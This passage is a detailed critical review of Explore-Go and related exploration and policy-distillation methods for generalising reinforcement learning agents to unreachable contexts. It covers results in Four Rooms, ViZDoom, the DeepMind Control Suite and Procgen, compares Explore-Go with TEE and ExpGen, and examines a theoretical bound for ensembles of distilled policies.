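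$$\tilde{p}(s) = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Pr(s_k = s \mid \pi_{PE})$$

leaving aside the episodes that end during exploration. The rewards and transitions are the same as before. PPO is therefore solving an ordinary MDP with more varied starting states, and its data are on-policy for that MDP. If the exploration policy is itself learning, $\tilde{p}$ drifts over the course of training. In the pseudo-code for PPO, both agents update only between batches, so the distribution stays fixed within each batch.

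### Why the targets are more accurate

In the corridor with states A, B and C, the target for A was wrong because the buffer had no step from B to C. With Explore-Go, an agent that takes over at A and moves to B must then act from B. It normally takes the action with the highest estimated value there, so the next transition tends to correct that estimate if it is too high.

The same correction happens at every later step until the agent reaches the goal or the time limit. So for a state far from the agent's usual routes, training also covers the later steps that the state's value depends on.

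Some estimates can still remain too low, because Explore-Go relies on the underlying algorithm to find the best route from each new start, and the targets are only as good as the routes it finds. Weltevrede and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that towards the end of training, most algorithms, even off-policy ones, mainly collect data from their own policy. By then, an Explore-Go agent should mostly be following good routes from many different places.

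### Where the exploration policy comes from

The simplest exploration policy picks actions at random, as on the coloured cross. This explores Four Rooms slowly, because two of the three actions are turns. In 25 random steps, an agent tries to move forward only about eight times, and those attempts often take it back the way it came or into a wall.

For the 2026 experiments, Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained the exploration policy on the baseline's count-based bonus:

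$$\eta(s,a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_g(s,a)}} \cdot \mathbb{I}\left[N_e(s,a) = 1\right]$$

$N_g$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ over all of training, and $N_e$ counts the same within the current episode. The last factor is 1 the first time the agent takes $a$ in $s$ in an episode and 0 after that. For example, taking an action in a state for the 400th time in training earns a bonus of 0.05 if it is the first time in the current episode. Moving back and forth between the same states therefore earns nothing after the first round trip.

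DQN gets its exploration policy almost for free. The baseline agent already learns two sets of values, $Q$ for the reward and $U$ for the bonus, and normally acts by

$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + \beta\, U(s,a) \right]$$

with $\beta = 0.01$. During the exploration phase it ignores $Q$ and takes the action with the highest $U$. This requires no additional network and no additional training.

The PPO baseline adds the bonus to the reward, so it has no separate values for exploration. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore train a second PPO agent alongside the main one. It acts only in the exploration phase and learns only from the steps taken there, and its only reward is 0.1 times the bonus. Because the main agent discards these steps, training the second agent needs no extra steps in the environment. It requires more computing power, but can run in parallel on separate hardware.

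### What the exploration phase costs

With $K = 50$, the exploration phase lasts 25 steps on average. If a trained agent needs $L$ further steps to reach the goal, the discarded share of all interaction is

$$\frac{K/2}{K/2 + L}$$

If $L = 15$, this is 25 out of 40 steps, or five eighths. At that rate, a run of eight million steps would leave three million for training.

Early in training, the agent discards a smaller share of its experience, about a quarter, because an untrained agent often wanders until the time limit of 100 steps. The share grows as the agent improves, since its attempts get shorter while the exploration phase stays the same length. With the same $K$, the share would be smaller in an environment with long solutions.

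### Earlier ways of varying the start

If a simulator can save and restore its state, the agent can start an episode in a new place without walking there. According to Weltevrede and colleagues, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) start episodes by teleporting the agent to states picked from its past observations. Tavakoli and colleagues wanted the agent to explore and perform better in its training environment, and did not study new contexts.

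Go-Explore (Ecoffet et al., 2021) also teleports the agent to a novel state, then has it continue exploring from there. Explore-Go is named for the reverse order, in which the agent first explores and then goes on to solve the environment.

Zhu and colleagues (2020), working on real-world robots, trained a separate policy, called a reset controller, to bring the agent to more varied starting states. This method is close to Explore-Go with a learned exploration policy. According to Weltevrede and colleagues, however, Zhu and colleagues argued for and showed a benefit only in reachable contexts, where even a lookup table could benefit.

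Domain randomisation generates new contexts by varying things such as a simulator's physics or textures. In Four Rooms, this would mean building new doorway arrangements. Domain randomisation requires control over the simulator and some idea of what to vary, whereas Explore-Go uses only the contexts the agent already has.

Weltevrede and colleagues cite Osband and colleagues (2019) and Ishfaq and colleagues (2021) as having already observed that wide coverage and accurate values together improve generalisation. Those studies concern a network filling in values between training samples in one very large environment. Weltevrede and colleagues add the claim that more varied reachable starting states can also help in unreachable contexts.

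### Results in Four Rooms

In the 2026 experiments, which used eight million steps and 20 seeds, Explore-Go significantly improved the return in unreachable contexts for both DQN and PPO. It also slowed learning and lowered PPO's training return.

In bigfish, EDE scored higher on both training and test levels, so it might just have learned the game better. That can't explain the PPO result, because PPO with Explore-Go did worse in its training contexts and better in new ones. One likely reason for the lower training return is that few episodes begin at the original starts, which the training score measures.

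The comparison also gives Explore-Go no advantage in data or tuning. The step counts in the plots include all environment steps, even the discarded ones. Weltevrede and colleagues tuned the learning rates, bonus weight and other settings for the baselines, with five seeds per combination, and kept these settings for Explore-Go. They then tuned only $K$, trying 25, 50 and 100, and chose 50 for both algorithms.

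The choice of $K$ made little difference to the test return, though it tended to fall when $K$ was too small or too large. Assuming again that the agent needs 15 steps to reach the goal, and ignoring the time limit, the three settings differ a good deal in cost:

| $K$ | Mean exploration phase | Share of steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 steps | 45% |
| 50 | 25 steps | 63% |
| 100 | 50 steps | 77% |

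$K$ has to be large enough to move the new starting states away from the old ones, but small enough to leave sufficient data to train on. The return changed little across this range, which suggests that the agents had more data than they needed, at least over eight million steps. An agent trained for far fewer steps might be more sensitive to $K$.

### Putting the exploration data back

DQN could in principle also learn from the discarded steps. When Weltevrede and colleagues added all of them to the replay buffer, the value error rose and the test return fell. The same change had made Explore-Go worse in their 2024 experiments, and they suggested that the exploration data might be too different from the agent's own behaviour.

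This ablation is among the better evidence that accuracy matters. The handover states come from the same walks as the discarded steps, so putting those steps back should add few new kinds of states to the training data. It mainly adds actions that the policy would not have chosen, with less reliable targets.

However, it also changes the mix of the data. If five eighths of all steps are exploratory, only about 190,000 of the buffer's 500,000 transitions would come from the agent's own attempts to reach the goal. The test return might have fallen even if the added targets had been correct, because the network trained on less of this useful data.

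The proportions may also explain why random transitions slightly improved the baseline's test return while exploration data lowered Explore-Go's. The baseline's data had little variety, and only a small fraction of random transitions was added to it. Explore-Go's data was already varied, so the exploration data brought little benefit and many doubtful targets.

### More exploration, worse values

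In a stronger test of the method, Weltevrede and colleagues examined whether continuous exploration would do just as well. They compared Explore-Go with DQN plus TEE, and with a DQN agent whose bonus weight they raised from 0.01 to 0.5.

The comparison used only TEE from EDE, without its other components, such as the ensemble that estimates uncertainty. All methods used the same count-based bonus, so the comparison tests when the agent explores rather than how sophisticated its exploration method is. It therefore doesn't show that Explore-Go would beat the full EDE.

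TEE had 50 collectors. Weltevrede and colleagues tried nine combinations of its two settings and kept the one with the best return in a separate set of unreachable contexts. The formula from EDE then gave bonus weights from 0.45 for the most exploratory collector to 0.03 for the least, which still explored about three times as strongly as the baseline.

TEE tried a larger share of the reachable state-action pairs than Explore-Go, but it did worse in new contexts. Its value error was much higher than Explore-Go's and fell only slowly to about the level of the baseline. The agent with the stronger bonus explored more than the baseline and kept more varied states in its buffer, but its values were no more accurate. It also learned more slowly and generalised worse than Explore-Go.

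Weltevrede and colleagues conclude from this that generalisation also depends on how accurate the values are in the states the agent explores. The results fit that conclusion, but the value error is averaged over all reachable states, and Explore-Go has more varied states in its buffer than the baseline. Part of Explore-Go's lower error may therefore come from wider coverage rather than better targets for the same states. Measuring the error only over states in the buffer would help separate the two.

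The argument about accuracy applies less to PPO, because the PPO baseline doesn't train on off-policy data and so has no exploratory steps with wrong targets for Explore-Go to remove. PPO's improvement in new contexts is therefore better evidence that varied starting states help than that wrong targets do harm.

### The same comparison in 2024

In October 2024, Weltevrede and colleagues had reported a similar comparison in a smaller Four Rooms and explained the results differently. The agents trained on 40 contexts and were tested on two sets, one reachable and one unreachable. Each test set reportedly had 120 contexts, but the paper describes four variants for each of 40 arrangements, which gives 160. The rooms measured 3×3, and the agents explored by taking random actions, with $K = 60$.

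Explore-Go improved the return in unreachable contexts for DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that learns both a policy and values. Training returns hardly changed. Weltevrede and colleagues also found that, across 50 seeds, DQN did significantly better with Explore-Go than with TEE in both reachable and unreachable contexts.

TEE was ahead by most other measures. It had tried more state-action pairs, and its buffer contained a larger share of the reachable states and of the reachable pairs. A check of every reachable state also showed that TEE chose the optimal action in a larger share of them.

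The researchers concluded that generalisation depends more on when an agent explores and how many reachable contexts it can solve than on how much it explores and in how many states it acts optimally. By their account, TEE's exploratory episodes find new states, but the agent doesn't go on to solve the environment from those states. Explore-Go makes it do so in every episode.

An agent can act optimally in more states without solving more contexts, even among the reachable ones, because a single wrong action can make many routes fail. This explains the apparent contradiction in TEE's results. For example, an agent that should move forward through a doorway might turn left instead. From its new direction it correctly turns right, which returns it to the state where it makes the mistake, so it keeps turning left and right until time runs out.

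This policy is optimal in 155 of the 156 states in one arrangement, or 99%, but it fails from every start whose route passes through the remaining state. Another policy might be wrong in 20 states, turning left three times where one right turn would do. It is optimal in 87% of states, but each mistake adds just two actions, so it can still reach the goal from everywhere. The return depends on reaching the goal, so the second policy scores higher.

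Explore-Go is well suited to finding the first kind of mistake, because an agent that gets stuck in a loop during training fills its buffer with data from the loop, while a collector that acts mostly at random soon leaves it. This would explain the 2024 results even if the agents had learned the same number of states, but the study didn't record where the agents went wrong.

TEE may also have been at a disadvantage. There were ten collectors, numbered from 0 to 9, and collector $i$ acted at random with probability

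$$\epsilon_i = \left(\frac{i}{9}\right)^{0.1}$$

This gives 0 for the first collector and between 0.80 and 1 for the other nine, so about 83% of all steps were random. Weltevrede and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.1 because it produced the most exploration of the five values they tried. They regarded the result as an upper limit on what TEE could achieve. That would follow only if more exploration always improved generalisation, and the experiment's results undermined that assumption. In the 2026 comparison, they chose TEE's settings by test-like performance, so that result is fairer to TEE.

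### Two explanations for one result

Weltevrede and colleagues changed their explanation before the 2026 publication. In the preprint *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation*, they had already moved to 200 contexts and credited accurate values instead of the number of contexts solved. The two explanations overlap, since the 2024 paper also argued that the extra states need correct targets, and that an agent gets them by following its own policy from those states. The researchers changed which quantity they measured and put at the centre of the argument.

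The 2024 study reports the share of states in which the agent acts optimally but not the value error, while the 2026 study reports the value error but not that share. The two studies also used different environments, networks and exploration methods. TEE may therefore have had accurate values in 2024, or may again have acted optimally in more states in 2026.

The first possibility is a problem for the newer explanation. With 3×3 rooms and 40 arrangements, there are at most 6,240 reachable states and 18,720 state-action pairs, while the buffer held 50,000 transitions. TEE's buffer contained a larger share of these pairs than Explore-Go's, so fewer of the links between states should have been missing, which is when bootstrapping ought to work well. TEE's better choice of actions suggests that its values were at least good enough to rank the actions correctly in more states.

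This can be reconciled with the argument about accuracy. As in the cross example, wrong values can force a DQN to use irrelevant features even when it ranks the actions correctly. The 2024 results would then show that a network that predicts values needs more than correct actions to generalise. But without a measurement of the value error, this is a guess made after the fact.

The results count against a simpler version of the data augmentation argument, in which an agent generalises better the more reachable states it gets right. TEE trained on more varied states and got more of them right, but still did worse in new contexts. Weltevrede and colleagues had also warned in 2024 that even a small number of samples with incorrect targets could be harmful. That claim needed softening too, because in 2026 a small fraction of random transitions raised the test return even though it also raised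 the value error.

Explore-Go also differs from TEE in three ways that neither explanation covers. Its agent begins most attempts away from the original starts, so it practises complete routes from many places. Most of its training data come from its current policy, whereas TEE's network has to fit data from many kinds of behaviour. Explore-Go also leaves exploration steps out of the buffer, so if five eighths of all steps are discarded, the same 500,000 slots cover about 1.3 million environment steps instead of half a million.

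The number of updates may differ too. In the general pseudo-code, only the steps after the handover count towards the next round of training. If the DQN experiments follow the pseudo-code, the network receives fewer updates over the same eight million steps, which could reduce overfitting. A baseline with equally few updates would test this.

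## Tests in Doom, continuous control and Procgen

Four Rooms is a small grid that the agent sees in full. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested Explore-Go in a first-person maze from the video game Doom and on two robot control problems, and an earlier version of their work covers all 16 Procgen games. The method clearly helped in Doom and on one of the control problems, but it made no clear difference in most Procgen games.

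### Searching for a vest in Doom

ViZDoom is a research platform built on Doom. In its scenario "My Way Home", the agent has to find a green vest in a maze of rooms and sees only what is in front of it. Normally, only the agent's starting position and direction change between episodes. Weltevrede and colleagues made the vest's position part of the context as well. It had 4 possible positions in training and 14 in the test, with both sets spread roughly evenly over the maze.

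They argue that every test context is unreachable because the agent can't move the vest. This is true only if the 14 test positions exclude the 4 training positions, and they don't state whether that is the case. If all 4 were among the 14 and each position was equally likely, 29% of test episodes would use a vest position from training.

The baseline is APPO, a version of PPO that gathers data and trains in parallel. Its recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. Episodes last up to 525 steps and $K$ is 200, so exploration takes 100 steps on average. A second agent explores and learns from a bonus called E3B, which replaces an episodic count where exact counting is impractical. The main agent's memory is usually cleared when it takes over from the second agent. Otherwise it would train with memories of a long exploration phase, which it never has at the start of a test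 episode.

Both agents reached similar training returns, but the one with Explore-Go did significantly better in the test. Weltevrede and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a plot. They also give the number of seeds as both 10 and 20. They say the 10 seeds generate the agent's starting position, its direction and the vest's position, so these may be the training contexts, and the 20 may be separate runs used for the averages. If so, the agent had only ten starting positions in training, and the exploration phase added many more.

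The Doom result is important because the theory of reachable states assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, whereas in Doom the agent doesn't know where the vest is until it comes into view. Until then, a test episode can look exactly like a training episode, even though the vest is in a new place. The agent's experience becomes new only once it sees the vest somewhere unfamiliar or has checked all four training positions without finding it.

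An agent that had memorised a tour of those four positions might not continue searching after the last one. Training to search from many places may have made the Explore-Go agent less dependent on such a tour. This is a guess, because the experiment measured only returns.

### Reaching new targets with a robot

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Finger Turn, a finger has to turn an object until the object's tip is on the target. Weltevrede and colleagues used the easy version of both. The context is the robot's initial pose and the target's position. The agent can change the pose but can't move the target, so a context with a new target position is unreachable.

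Most other robots in the suite have no varying target, so all their contexts are reachable from one another. In the 2024 study of reachable tasks, Weltevrede and colleagues tested two of these robots, on the tasks Cheetah Run and Walker Walk. They found no significant gap between training and test returns, which left little for exploration to improve.

Researchers usually train agents on the suite's full range of contexts. Here, agents trained on only 5 contexts when their input was a short list of numbers describing the robot and target, and on 30 when their input was images. The test used 100 episodes from the full range. Explore-Go began each training episode with up to 200 random actions.

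This exploration uses up less useful training time than in Four Rooms. Episodes last 500 steps, but a skilled agent reaches the target within roughly the first hundred and then holds still. If the exploration phase counts towards the 500 steps, it mainly replaces this idle time.

Between 2024 and 2026, the researchers' description of the results became more cautious:

| Input | Algorithm | Training contexts | 2024 version | 2026 version |
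|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | SAC | 5 | Higher test returns on both problems (10 seeds) | Slight advantage of questionable significance (30 seeds) |
| Images | RAD | 30 | Better generalisation on both problems (10 seeds) | Significantly better generalisation, at least on Finger Turn (10 seeds) |

Tripling the number of seeds shrinks the standard error of an average by a factor of about 1.7, so a real advantage of the same size should have become easier to see. Instead, the advantage in the first row became doubtful, which suggests that chance contributed to the 2024 result.

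Results also vary, independently of exploration, because each run trains on its own set of contexts. One run may get five targets spread over the whole area while another gets five that lie close together. The main text of the 2026 paper still lists SAC among the algorithms that Explore-Go improves, but the better evidence that it improves SAC comes from Four Rooms in the 2024 study.

### A gain on top of random cropping

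The image result is more informative because RAD already uses data augmentation. RAD is SAC trained on randomly cropped images. The cropping discourages the network from relying on exact screen positions, much like the random shifts in the jumping game.

Cropping shifts the robot and the target together in the image, so it can't show the same target with the robot in a new pose, as exploration can. If exploration only taught the network to ignore the same features as cropping does, it would have added little on Finger Turn. The gain there suggests that exploration adds useful variation that cropping doesn't, so it may be worth trying even in a system that already augments its images.

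The test contexts have new initial poses as well as new targets, so the gain doesn't show that the agent copes better with the new targets themselves. Part of it may come from familiarity with more poses.

The augmentation account could explain why Explore-Go helped agents with image input more, because an image contains many more irrelevant features that a network could come to rely on than a short list of numbers does. But the image agents also had six times as many targets. The agents with numeric input had only five, and although exploration could show them those targets from many poses, their networks still had to generalise from five examples to every other target. The experiments changed the input, the algorithm and the number of contexts together, so they don't show which change made the difference.

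### Explore-Go on Procgen

The least favourable results are also the oldest, and come from the June 2024 paper that introduced Explore-Go. Weltevrede and colleagues combined Explore-Go with PPO on all 16 Procgen games, with $K$ set to 200 throughout. They trained in the usual way, with five seeds per game, and tested on 100 levels from the full range.

Random actions rarely lead far in these games, so the researchers trained a separate exploration agent with random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights stay fixed. The exploration agent's reward is the prediction error, which is larger for images unlike those seen earlier in training.

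Weltevrede and colleagues report that Explore-Go appeared to improve the test return in bigfish, plunder and starpilot. It may have done slightly worse than PPO in chaser and ninja. There was no significant difference in the other eleven games: bossfight, caveflyer, climber, coinrun, dodgeball, fruitbot, heist, jumper, leaper, maze and miner.

The researchers point out that in the three games with apparent gains, other objects move by themselves, so the screen changes a great deal even if the player hardly moves. Even a poor exploration agent can therefore hand control to the main agent in varied states. In many of the other games, Explore-Go either had no effect or only slowed learning, since the main agent trained on fewer steps. The researchers therefore suspect that their exploration agent explored poorly. Earlier studies had found that exploration methods designed for a single environment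 can fail when levels change from episode to episode.

Using the same $K$ for every game may have added to the problem. Procgen games differ in episode length, and Weltevrede and colleagues chose $K = 200$ to be long enough for all of them. In a game with short episodes, many episodes would end during the exploration phase, before the main agent took over, and so give it nothing to train on.

For Four Rooms and Doom, they later used bonuses that also depend on what the agent has done in the current episode, which several studies had found important in environments with many contexts. Neither later version of the work includes Procgen results, with or without these bonuses. This omission matters because they acknowledge in the 2026 paper that most of their experiments require the agent to reach a particular state, whereas Procgen includes games with other objectives, such as bigfish.

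### When ignoring details is not enough

A poor exploration agent may explain the lack of improvement in maze and heist. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, arguing that learning to ignore irrelevant features can't solve such games because the right route depends on the particular level.

Zisselman and colleagues' main illustration is a version of maze that hides the walls and the goal. The agent sees only its own position, so there are no misleading colours or patterns to ignore. They trained a recurrent agent on 128 of these mazes. It reached the goal in 85% of training episodes, but in new mazes it did no better than an untrained network. An agent with memory can work out which training maze it is in from the moves that succeed or fail, and then follow a memorised route, but it has no memorised route for a new maze.

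The experiment shows that an agent can memorise its training levels even without irrelevant details to rely on. It doesn't prove that the ordinary maze has no general solution, since there the agent sees the whole layout, which is enough to work out the best route. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had already seen a similar problem. They forced an agent to hide which version of the jumping game it was playing, and it still failed on new versions.

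### Exploring during the test

The solution that Zisselman and colleagues propose is to explore in the test itself. It builds on their finding that exploration can generalise better than the pursuit of reward. They trained a policy to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the states of a level, with no reward from the game. At each step its reward is

$$r_t = \log \lVert s_t - \tilde{s}_t \rVert$$

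where $s_t$ is a reduced version of the current image and $\tilde{s}_t$ is the second most similar earlier image from the same episode. The agent earns more by going where the screen looks unlike anything earlier in the episode. It also learns to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the episode and with it the rewards. The policy has a memory, which was essential for exploring mazes well.

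With 200 training levels, agents trained to explore got 1.7% less exploration reward on new levels than on training levels in maze, 8.5% less in jumper and 4.3% less in miner. Agents trained on the game's own reward got 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1% less of that reward. The 1.7% for maze may be too low, since a separate comparison with the same choice of $\tilde{s}_t$ gave 7.7%, but that is still far below 38.8%. Exploration had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except ninja.

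The exploration policy doesn't solve tasks by itself, so the full method, ExpGen, combines it with ten networks trained separately to maximise reward. At each step of a test episode, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten networks agree on it. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a short, random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough of them agree again. The number of steps is random because a fixed rule could trap the agent in a loop, where the exploration policy moves it one way and the ten networks move it back.

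The number of networks that must agree ranges from eight in heist to just one in starpilot and four other games. A single network always agrees with itself, so the agent presumably never explored in those five games.

The table shows Zisselman and colleagues' test scores, averaged over ten runs, next to the outcome of the Explore-Go experiment. IDAAC, the earlier PPO-based method, trains its network to ignore misleading features and learns the policy separately from the values.

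| Game | Explore-Go compared with PPO | PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | Perhaps better | 2.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | Perhaps better | 7.8 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Starpilot | Perhaps better | 24.9 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| Chaser | Perhaps worse | 3.1 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Ninja | Perhaps worse | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Jumper | No clear difference | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
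| Heist | No clear difference | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Maze | No clear difference | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The scores in maze and heist correspond to success rates of 83% and 74%. IDAAC brought no improvement in maze and only a small one in heist. In bigfish and plunder, by contrast, ExpGen did well only when it built on IDAAC. Dodgeball remained difficult for every method, and ExpGen scored 2.9 there with PPO and 2.8 with IDAAC.

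The quality of the exploration also matters. An agent that took random actions whenever the networks disagreed scored 6.2 in maze, compared with 8.2 for ExpGen in the same experiment. LEEP, an earlier method by Ghosh and colleagues that also acts more or less at random in such cases, scored 6.6.

ExpGen needs much more training than a single agent does. If all eleven networks trained for the usual 25 million steps, they used 275 million in total. Zisselman and colleagues argue that more training wouldn't help the other methods. When they trained IDAAC for 100 million steps on maze and jumper, its test score peaked at around 25 million steps.

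Exploring during the test can also be dangerous. A wrong turn in a video game does little harm, but a robot may break something. Zisselman and colleagues suggest estimating how good each action is, so the agent can avoid actions that look harmful.

### What this means for the augmentation account

ExpGen trains its reward-seeking networks in the ordinary way, and the agent does better because it has a sensible fallback when they fail. ExpGen therefore doesn't test whether exploration during training improves a network's features, but it shows that exploration can improve test scores without acting as data augmentation.

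One experiment tests the effect of exploration during training more directly. Zisselman and colleagues trained a single PPO agent in Maze on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward. The best weighting put a tenth of the total on exploration, and with it the agent did better on new levels than ordinary PPO but worse than ExpGen. The added reward changed the agent's goal as well as its data, so the comparison can't show that the extra states caused the gain.

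The table offers some indirect support for the augmentation account. IDAAC scores far above PPO in all three games where Explore-Go may have helped, as we would expect if exploration works by making a network less sensitive to irrelevant features. But the match is loose, because IDAAC also more than doubled PPO's score in chaser, where Explore-Go may have done harm. The moving objects in the three games also explain the pattern equally well.

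Maze shows a limit of the argument from the coloured cross. On the cross, visiting every reachable state breaks the misleading link with colour. In maze, an agent that has visited every reachable state can still take a shortcut by recognising the level and recalling the best move from its current position. This rule is correct in every reachable state of all 200 training levels, so however much the agent explores them, it will never find a state where the rule fails.

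The same shortcut exists in Four Rooms, where exploration did help. Exploration can make memorising harder there, because the network has to store a move for every position instead of one route per context. Whether this leads the network to learn a general rule instead presumably depends on how hard that rule is to learn. Finding a path through a large maze may be too hard to learn from 200 examples, whichever states the network trains on.

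We also don't know why the exploration policy of Zisselman and colleagues generalises so well. They suggest that it has less to memorise, since it contains no information about the rewards in the training levels. Another possibility is that exploring a maze requires only a simple local rule, such as keeping a wall on one side. The policy may also generalise because an exploring agent trains on nearly every position in each maze, and under the augmentation account such broad coverage should help.

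Explore-Go could help separate these explanations, because it lets a reward-seeking agent start from the places an exploration policy reaches. It made no clear difference in maze, which counts against coverage as the explanation, but this evidence is weak if the RND agent explored badly. In maze, Zisselman and colleagues' policy earned over 90% as much exploration reward as a hand-written wall-following strategy. Neither paper runs Explore-Go with that policy, which would show whether better exploration was all that was missing.

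### Evidence from other groups

The results for Explore-Go in Doom, the Control Suite and Procgen all come from the Delft group that developed it. Other groups have found evidence for the broader idea that exploration helps in new contexts, but they used different methods, such as EDE and ExpGen.

Weltevrede and colleagues also cite Jesson and colleagues (2024), who improved generalisation on Procgen with an algorithm that explores by Thompson sampling. That algorithm includes other changes, so we can't tell from its scores alone how much exploration contributed. None of these results replaces an independent test of Explore-Go on unreachable contexts. The Delft group has published its code, so other researchers could run one and check whether the 14 vest positions in the Doom test include the 4 from training.

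## Distilling a trained policy on more states

More exploration changes the states a reinforcement learning agent trains on, its value targets and the policy it learns. The experiments with Explore-Go and TEE couldn't fully separate these changes. Policy distillation comes closer to changing the states alone. It trains a new network, the student, to match the outputs of a finished policy, the teacher, on a chosen set of states. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which states to use.

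In the simplest case, both policies output a single number, such as the force on a joint. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ states, the student $\pi_\theta$ minimises its squared distance from the teacher $\pi_\beta$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{D}}\left(\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_\beta(s)\right)^2$$

The formula contains no reward and no estimate of the next state's value. In the corridor with states A, B and C, a teacher that moves right at A supplies the label "right" even if the data contain no step from B to C. The label also doesn't depend on how the agent got to A, so researchers can collect the states with any behaviour.

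Lyle and colleagues (2022) had already found that a student sometimes does better in new contexts than its teacher, even though it is trained to imitate that teacher. They attributed this partly to bootstrapping, which makes the learned value function less smooth, and partly to the student's targets being fixed, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's targets change as it learns. Neither explanation shows which states the student should copy the teacher on.

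### When the teacher is wrong

The teacher's labels can still be wrong in states unlike any it trained on, because its outputs there are extrapolations. The distillation loss does not correct these errors.

Suppose ordinary PPO on the coloured cross had learned to rely entirely on the background colour. It would act correctly in the eight states on its best routes, but in the other 24 it would still go by colour, labelling every blue state "down". For a student trained on all 32 labels, colour would predict every label and position only eight. The extra states would therefore teach the student the shortcut more firmly than the eight alone. If the teacher had learned to use position instead, position would predict all 32 labels and colour only eight.

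Distillation therefore removes the errors that pass from one value estimate to the next, but the student can still copy the teacher's mistakes. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) trains the student on rewards as well as on the teacher's behaviour, with the aim of helping it surpass the teacher and reducing the risk of overfitting to an imperfect one. But this brings back reinforcement learning, which makes the effect of training on more states harder to isolate.

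### Contexts that are rotated copies

For their theory, Weltevrede and colleagues assume that contexts are transformed copies of one another. Their example is a simplified Reacher with a two-jointed arm, where each context puts the shoulder at a different point on a circle around the target. The arm can't move its shoulder, so a context with a new shoulder position is unreachable.

The actions are the torques on the two joints. If we rotate the whole scene around the target, the same torques still bring the hand to it, so the best action doesn't change. The shoulder is at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees in training, but can be at any angle in the test.

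The general assumption uses a group, which is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, such as all rotations. Let $G$ be the full group, $B$ a finite subgroup of it, and $\bar S$ a base set of states. The matrix $\psi(g)$ applies the transformation $g$ to a state's coordinates. The optimal policy must then visit exactly these states:

$$\text{all contexts: } \{\psi(g)s : g\in G,\, s\in\bar S\} \qquad \text{training contexts: } \{\psi(b)s : b\in B,\, s\in\bar S\}$$

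The policy must also take the same action in $s$ and in every transformed copy of $s$. The training data are then the base states with full data augmentation under $B$, and the test measures whether the policy is invariant under the rest of $G$.

How far the test can stray from the training data is measured by

$$\kappa = \max_{g\in G}\,\min_{b\in B}\,\lVert\psi(g)-\psi(b)\rVert$$

To compute $\kappa$, we find the transformation in $G$ that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in $B$ and take the distance between the two. Two rotations that differ by an angle $\alpha$ are $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ apart. With four training positions, no test position is more than 45 degrees from its nearest training position, so $\kappa = 2\sin(22.5°)\approx 0.77$. With two training positions, the largest angle is 90 degrees and $\kappa$ is 1.41, and with eight it is 22.5 degrees and $\kappa$ is 0.39.

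### The bound and its terms

The student in the theorem is an ensemble of $N$ networks. They differ only in their random starting weights, and the ensemble's output is their average. If the teacher is optimal on its routes in the training contexts, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_{\hat\pi})\right)}\left(\kappa\,\bar C_\Theta+\frac{\bar C_\Sigma(\epsilon)}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

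The left side is how much less return the student $\hat\pi$ gets than the optimal policy in the test contexts. The teacher may be arbitrarily bad outside its training routes, because the student never copies it there.

The proof starts from the fact that every state on an optimal test route is a transformed copy of a training state and has the same best action. An infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, trained until it fits its labels, outputs exactly the right action in the training state. A result by Gerken and Kessel (2024) limits how much the ensemble's output can change between the training state and its copy, which gives the term $\kappa\,\bar C_\Theta$. This term depends on how densely the training transformations cover the full group.

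A finite ensemble only approximates the infinite one. Its networks agree on the training states but differ elsewhere because they started from different weights. Averaging $N$ networks reduces the random error from these differences in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, to about 32% of a single network's with ten networks and 10% with a hundred. Averaging does not reduce any error that all the networks share.

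The fraction in front converts errors in actions into lost return. $L_R$ and $L_T$ limit how sharply rewards and next states can change when the state and action change slightly, and $L_{\hat\pi}$ limits how sharply the student's actions can change with the state. The bound holds only if $\gamma L_T(1+L_{\hat\pi})<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the constants must therefore guarantee that the distance between two nearby states grows by less than about 1% per step.

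Even then, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If $\gamma L_T(1+L_{\hat\pi})$ is 0.9 and $L_R$ is 1, the fraction equals 1,000. An average action error of 0.01 could then reduce the return by up to 10, in a task where a good policy earns about 1.2. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that lowering an upper bound does not necessarily improve performance.

They also conclude that a larger subgroup lowers the bound because it lowers $\kappa$. This conclusion treats $\bar C_\Theta$ as fixed, but $\bar C_\Theta$ depends on the training data. In the proof, one of its factors is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all training states, which grows by 41% when the number of rotations doubles. Going from two positions to four divides $\kappa$ by 1.85, which more than offsets this growth. But another factor, which depends on the network and the labels, also changes, and the proof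 doesn't show that the whole product must fall.

### What the symmetry assumption excludes

The theorem doesn't cover the coloured cross, although the cross inspired much of the augmentation argument. The theorem applies only to transformations that preserve the length of the state vector, as rotations do. The image of the cross has a squared length of 23.5 on a blue background and 69.5 on a white one, so no such transformation turns one into the other.

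The theorem covers only transformations that leave the best action unchanged, so it doesn't cover rotating the cross either. A quarter turn clockwise moves the agent from the northern arm to the eastern arm, where the best action is left instead of down.

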